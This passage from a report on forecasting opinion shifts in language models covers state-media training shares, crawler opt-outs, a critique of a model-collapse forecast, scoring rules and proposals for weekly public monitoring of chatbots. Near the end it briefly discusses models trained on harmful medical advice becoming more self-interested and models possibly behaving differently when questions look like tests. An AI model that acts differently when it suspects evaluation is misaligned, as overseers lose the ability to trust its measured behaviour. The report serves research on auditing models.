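Even with all five inputs set to their high values, the forecast rise is 5.6 points, which is below the default noise floor. For a well-covered subject in English, better inputs would therefore make the forecast more accurate, but the predicted change would still be too small to test on a single new model.

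### A narrow subject with few sources

The same method predicts a larger change where a few outlets supply much of the text. Li and colleagues found that state media make up 8.3% of Turkmen web pages, 7.0% of Serbian pages in Latin script and 6.8% of Khmer pages. The share is 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, because those languages have so much other text. The shares are probably higher on political subjects, as Waight and colleagues found for state-coordinated articles in Chinese training text.

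Suppose a small country has its own language and a government housing programme. All its independent news sites then block AI crawlers, and a model developer also removes their old pages from its training data, as the developers of the Swiss model Apertus did with sites that opted out.

| Source | Share before | Share after | Passages that favour the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| State media | 30% | 50% | 95% |
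| Independent news | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Other sites | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Average support | 62.5% | 77.5% | |

Human-written text moves by 15 points. If AI writes 17% of the new text and that portion again moves by 5 points, the corpus moves by 13.3. Sensitivity may be close to 1, since the model has little else to learn from. Survival might be 0.4 to 0.7, because few of the developer's staff are likely to read the language or check the model's answers in it. The released model then moves by 5.3 to 9.3 points, several times as far as in the rent-cap forecast.

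Detecting the shift would take 5 to 15 model lines at the top of that range and 16 to 46 at the bottom. Major developers could together supply the smaller numbers. The forecast is still fragile, because the predicted shift would be much smaller if the developer kept the old articles or bought a licence from one large independent paper.

Waight and colleagues conclude that institutions other than state media can influence models too. They base this on a small study of public health information, which covered 41 different vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries.

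### A forecast of model collapse by 2035

People have made related forecasts before, and two of them show what can go wrong. Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, predicted that model collapse would occur around 2035. They took English Wikipedia pages from Common Crawl for each year from 2013 to 2025 and ran them through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Comparing these lists gave each pair of pages a similarity score, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same. They fitted a curve to the yearly averages:

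**similarity = 0.35 + 0.0935 × (1 − e^(−0.1029 × (year − 2013)))**

The similarity curve starts at 0.35 and levels off at about 0.44. Satharasi and Iyengar place collapse at the point where similarity has completed 90% of that rise, which gives a forecast of 2035.

That date comes from the shape of the curve and is unrelated to how models fail. Any curve that levels off eventually reaches 90% of its total rise, even if the final level is harmless. Here the threshold is a similarity of 0.434, and the curve had already reached 0.416 by 2025. Satharasi and Iyengar trained no models, so they have no evidence that a further rise of 0.018 would do any damage. Their conclusion also describes the threshold as "a 90% or greater similarity rate", but the fitted curve never reaches even half that level.

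The curve doesn't fit their explanation either. They attribute the rise to AI-written text, but about 85% of the rise up to 2025 had happened by 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. They suggest that websites were already using older language software for tasks such as translation, but they don't show that it wrote any of these pages. The fitted curve also flattens every year, from a rise of about 0.010 a year at the start to 0.003 by 2025, so the change it describes slowed as chatbots spread.

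Other causes are at least as plausible. The number of pages varied between years, and Common Crawl may have picked up different kinds of article. The paper gives its filter as "wikipedia.com", but the encyclopedia's articles are at wikipedia.org, so it isn't clear which pages the sample contained. Even a sound measurement of Wikipedia would cover only one closely edited site. Collapse also depends on whether developers keep older human text in their training data. Satharasi and Iyengar reasonably call their estimate preliminary, but more years of the same data would not fix these problems.

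### Models that predicted survey answers

*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) tested the second forecast by asking language models to predict answers to the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972. GPT-3.5 received results up to 2010 for 16 questions, on subjects such as marijuana, abortion and trust, and predicted the results for 2024. Its average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change. The paper's table marks the predicted direction of change as correct for 14 of the 16 questions, though the text gives 15.

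This comparison favors the model because GPT-3.5's training data ran to September 2021 and may have covered most of the changes the model was meant to predict. A no-change forecast starting from the latest survey before that date would have been a fairer baseline.

Ghenis also ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, whose training data ended before the 2024 survey began. Acceptance of same-sex relationships had risen from 13% in 1990 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% range of 66% to 72%. The survey result was 55%. A forecast that repeated the 2021 figure would have been off by 7 points, half of GPT-4o's error.

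The survey's move from face-to-face interviews to the web may explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it. The blog post *Backlash of Homophobia?* describes a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans who called same-sex relations morally acceptable dropped from 71% to 64% in 2023. The post gives reasons to doubt that the drop will last. Even if it proves temporary, a forecast for 2024 still had to predict that year's result accurately.

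The models' ranges were generally too narrow. Across 17 questions, ranges that should have contained the true answer 80% of the time contained it only 59% of the time. Ghenis widened them by 21% to correct this, but chose that figure using the same 2024 results, so the correction still needs testing on later surveys.

A long trend in writers' opinions on rent caps is a reason to expect some further movement in the same direction, but a forecaster who extends it in a straight line will do worst when opinion turns.

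### Writing the forecast down and scoring it

A forecaster should publish a dated forecast before the new model comes out. It should name the model line, questions, languages and scoring method, and include every input so that others can see which input was wrong. Choosing the topic after seeing the results exaggerates the shift. For example, in a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven traits in a model trained on subtly harmful medical advice. Self-interest showed one of the clearest shifts, about 18 points, but with new questions written for that trait, the shift was 12 points.

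The forecast also has to specify whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained copies of an open Qwen model on medical advice and varied the harmful share. With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice gave the unselfish answer 1 point less often than a copy trained only on good advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. A successor that reasons for longer by default could therefore look unchanged even if its underlying tendencies had shifted, so it is safer to test with reasoning on and off.

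Before comparing model generations, the forecaster should test the old model twice and check that the two results agree. If the new model then shows no change, the forecaster should report that result with an uncertainty range, because a test that could miss an 8-point shift can't refute a forecast of a 2-point shift.

The prediction should be a probability range for the measured change. The rent-cap forecast's range of 0.7 to 2.4 points covers only the effect of public text. Changes between model generations are typically about 11 points (the root-mean-square in Fan and colleagues' data), so an 80% range around the central forecast of 1.5 points runs from about −12.5 to +15.5. The chance that support rises at all is only about 55%.

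A standard score for such ranges rewards narrow ones but penalises misses. For an 80% range,

**score = width + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside**

Lower scores are better. Suppose support rises by 9 points. A forecaster who gave 0.7 to 2.4 as the whole range scores 1.7 + 10 × 6.6, or 67.7. The honest range scores 28. A no-change baseline of −14 to +14 also scores 28, so we can't tell from this result whether the forecaster knew anything useful. On average, the forecast would have only about 2% less squared error than assuming no change.

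Scoring many topics together would help. If the expected shifts were all about 1.5 points and the noise on each topic were independent, the forecaster would need roughly 420 topics to show that the forecasts beat the baseline. Choosing comparisons in which much of the noise cancels out takes less work.

### Comparisons that isolate the text

Changes in post-training usually affect many topics at once, while the loss of a newspaper mainly affects the subjects it covered. A forecaster can use this by comparing two groups of topics within the same pair of models:

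**effect of text = change on affected topics − change on unaffected topics**

Suppose some towns' newspapers barred Common Crawl's crawler in 2024 and others did not. The forecaster asks an older and a newer model about the rent debate in each town. If support for a rent cap rises by 6 points in the first group of towns and by 4 in the second, the estimated effect of barring the crawler is 2 points. Subtracting one rise from the other removes any change the developer made to the model's answers on rents in general.

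This could make a small shift detectable. If the change for a single town typically varied by 5 points for unrelated reasons, one pair of models and about 70 towns in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 2.4 points. The 5-point figure is a guess, which a forecaster could check on two model generations trained before the opt-outs. The newspapers that opted out are probably larger and more often behind paywalls than those that didn't, so the towns should also match in size and in how their papers covered rents beforehand.

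A forecaster could also compare languages, recording how much more favourably models describe each government in its national language than in English, then predicting that the gap will widen where independent outlets close or block crawlers. In Waight and colleagues' audit, the link between this gap and press freedom stayed the same when Chinese or Spanish replaced English as the comparison language, so the result need not depend on English. But Waight and colleagues warn that companies could remove the gap by translating questions internally or by extensive fine-tuning, in which case a closed gap would be no evidence about the training text.

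Web search can produce the same pattern even if training has no effect. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when AI systems cited a country's own outlets, state-controlled media received 16.7% of the citations if the question was in the national language and 6.0% if it was in English. When Li and colleagues gave models state media articles to consult on territorial disputes, the models' answers moved towards the publishing country's claims. Forecasters should switch search off and leave out of the comparison any product that doesn't allow this.

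Forecasts can be tested most clearly on open models with published training data, because a forecaster can check whether the text changed before looking for an effect. Li and colleagues have released their labelled state media articles, so someone could train one model on all of FineWeb and another on FineWeb without the state-controlled outlets, and give both the same post-training. Any difference larger than the noise between training runs would come from those outlets. The experiment would cost far more than asking models a set of questions, and its result might not hold for much larger commercial models.

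### Standing public monitoring

All these comparisons need a record of how older models answered, and nobody can create one after a model is withdrawn. xAI no longer offered Grok 3 by the time of Timoneda's main study, so Timoneda could compare two releases of Grok only because an archive of conversations with Grok 3 existed from February 2026. The record also needs to include individual answers. Fan and colleagues kept only the totals for each test, so they could not compare two generations question by question.

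Metaxa and Engler argue that researchers should stop relying on occasional audits and build permanent monitoring systems that put the same questions to many models every day or week. Their system, AI Watchman, tests models on hundreds of topics each week. Its results suggest that GPT-4.1 refused more questions about Israel in August 2025, a change that a yearly audit could easily have missed. They compare this work to long-running surveys that follow families and workers.

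Metaxa and Engler don't expect AI companies to provide the data. Social media platforms gave researchers only intermittent access, and the two think AI companies have similar reasons to avoid criticism. They want legal protection for people who test models without permission, because some platforms have sued or threatened researchers.

Cost is the most immediate obstacle they name. Their preliminary work suggests that each prompt needs 15 to 25 repeats. Vasilyev cites a supporting test of three chatbots, in which repeating a question in a new chat changed the answer's accuracy for up to 53% of prompts. Asking five questions on each of 200 topics, 20 times a week, on six models would produce about 6.2 million answers a year. At an assumed half a cent per answer, that would cost about $31,000, or $310,000 in ten languages, before paying anyone to run the system or check the scoring. A university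 group would struggle to pay this every year, but a national statistics office could.

Several weeks of answers around each release would be enough to forecast the next generation of models. The stronger reason to measure weekly all year is to catch unannounced updates.

Forecasters need data on public text as well as on chatbots' answers. The same organisation that monitors the chatbots could sample each new web crawl, estimate who wrote the pages on its chosen topics, and record which sites had blocked which crawlers. It would then have public text and chatbot answers on the same topics from the same months.

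If a monitor published all its questions, developers could train on them, so it should keep some private and compare models' answers on the two sets. Models may also behave differently when a question looks like a test. Kaplan found no sign of this, since answers to the most test-like questions drifted as much as answers to the others, but could not rule it out. Including questions that real users have asked would be a sensible precaution.
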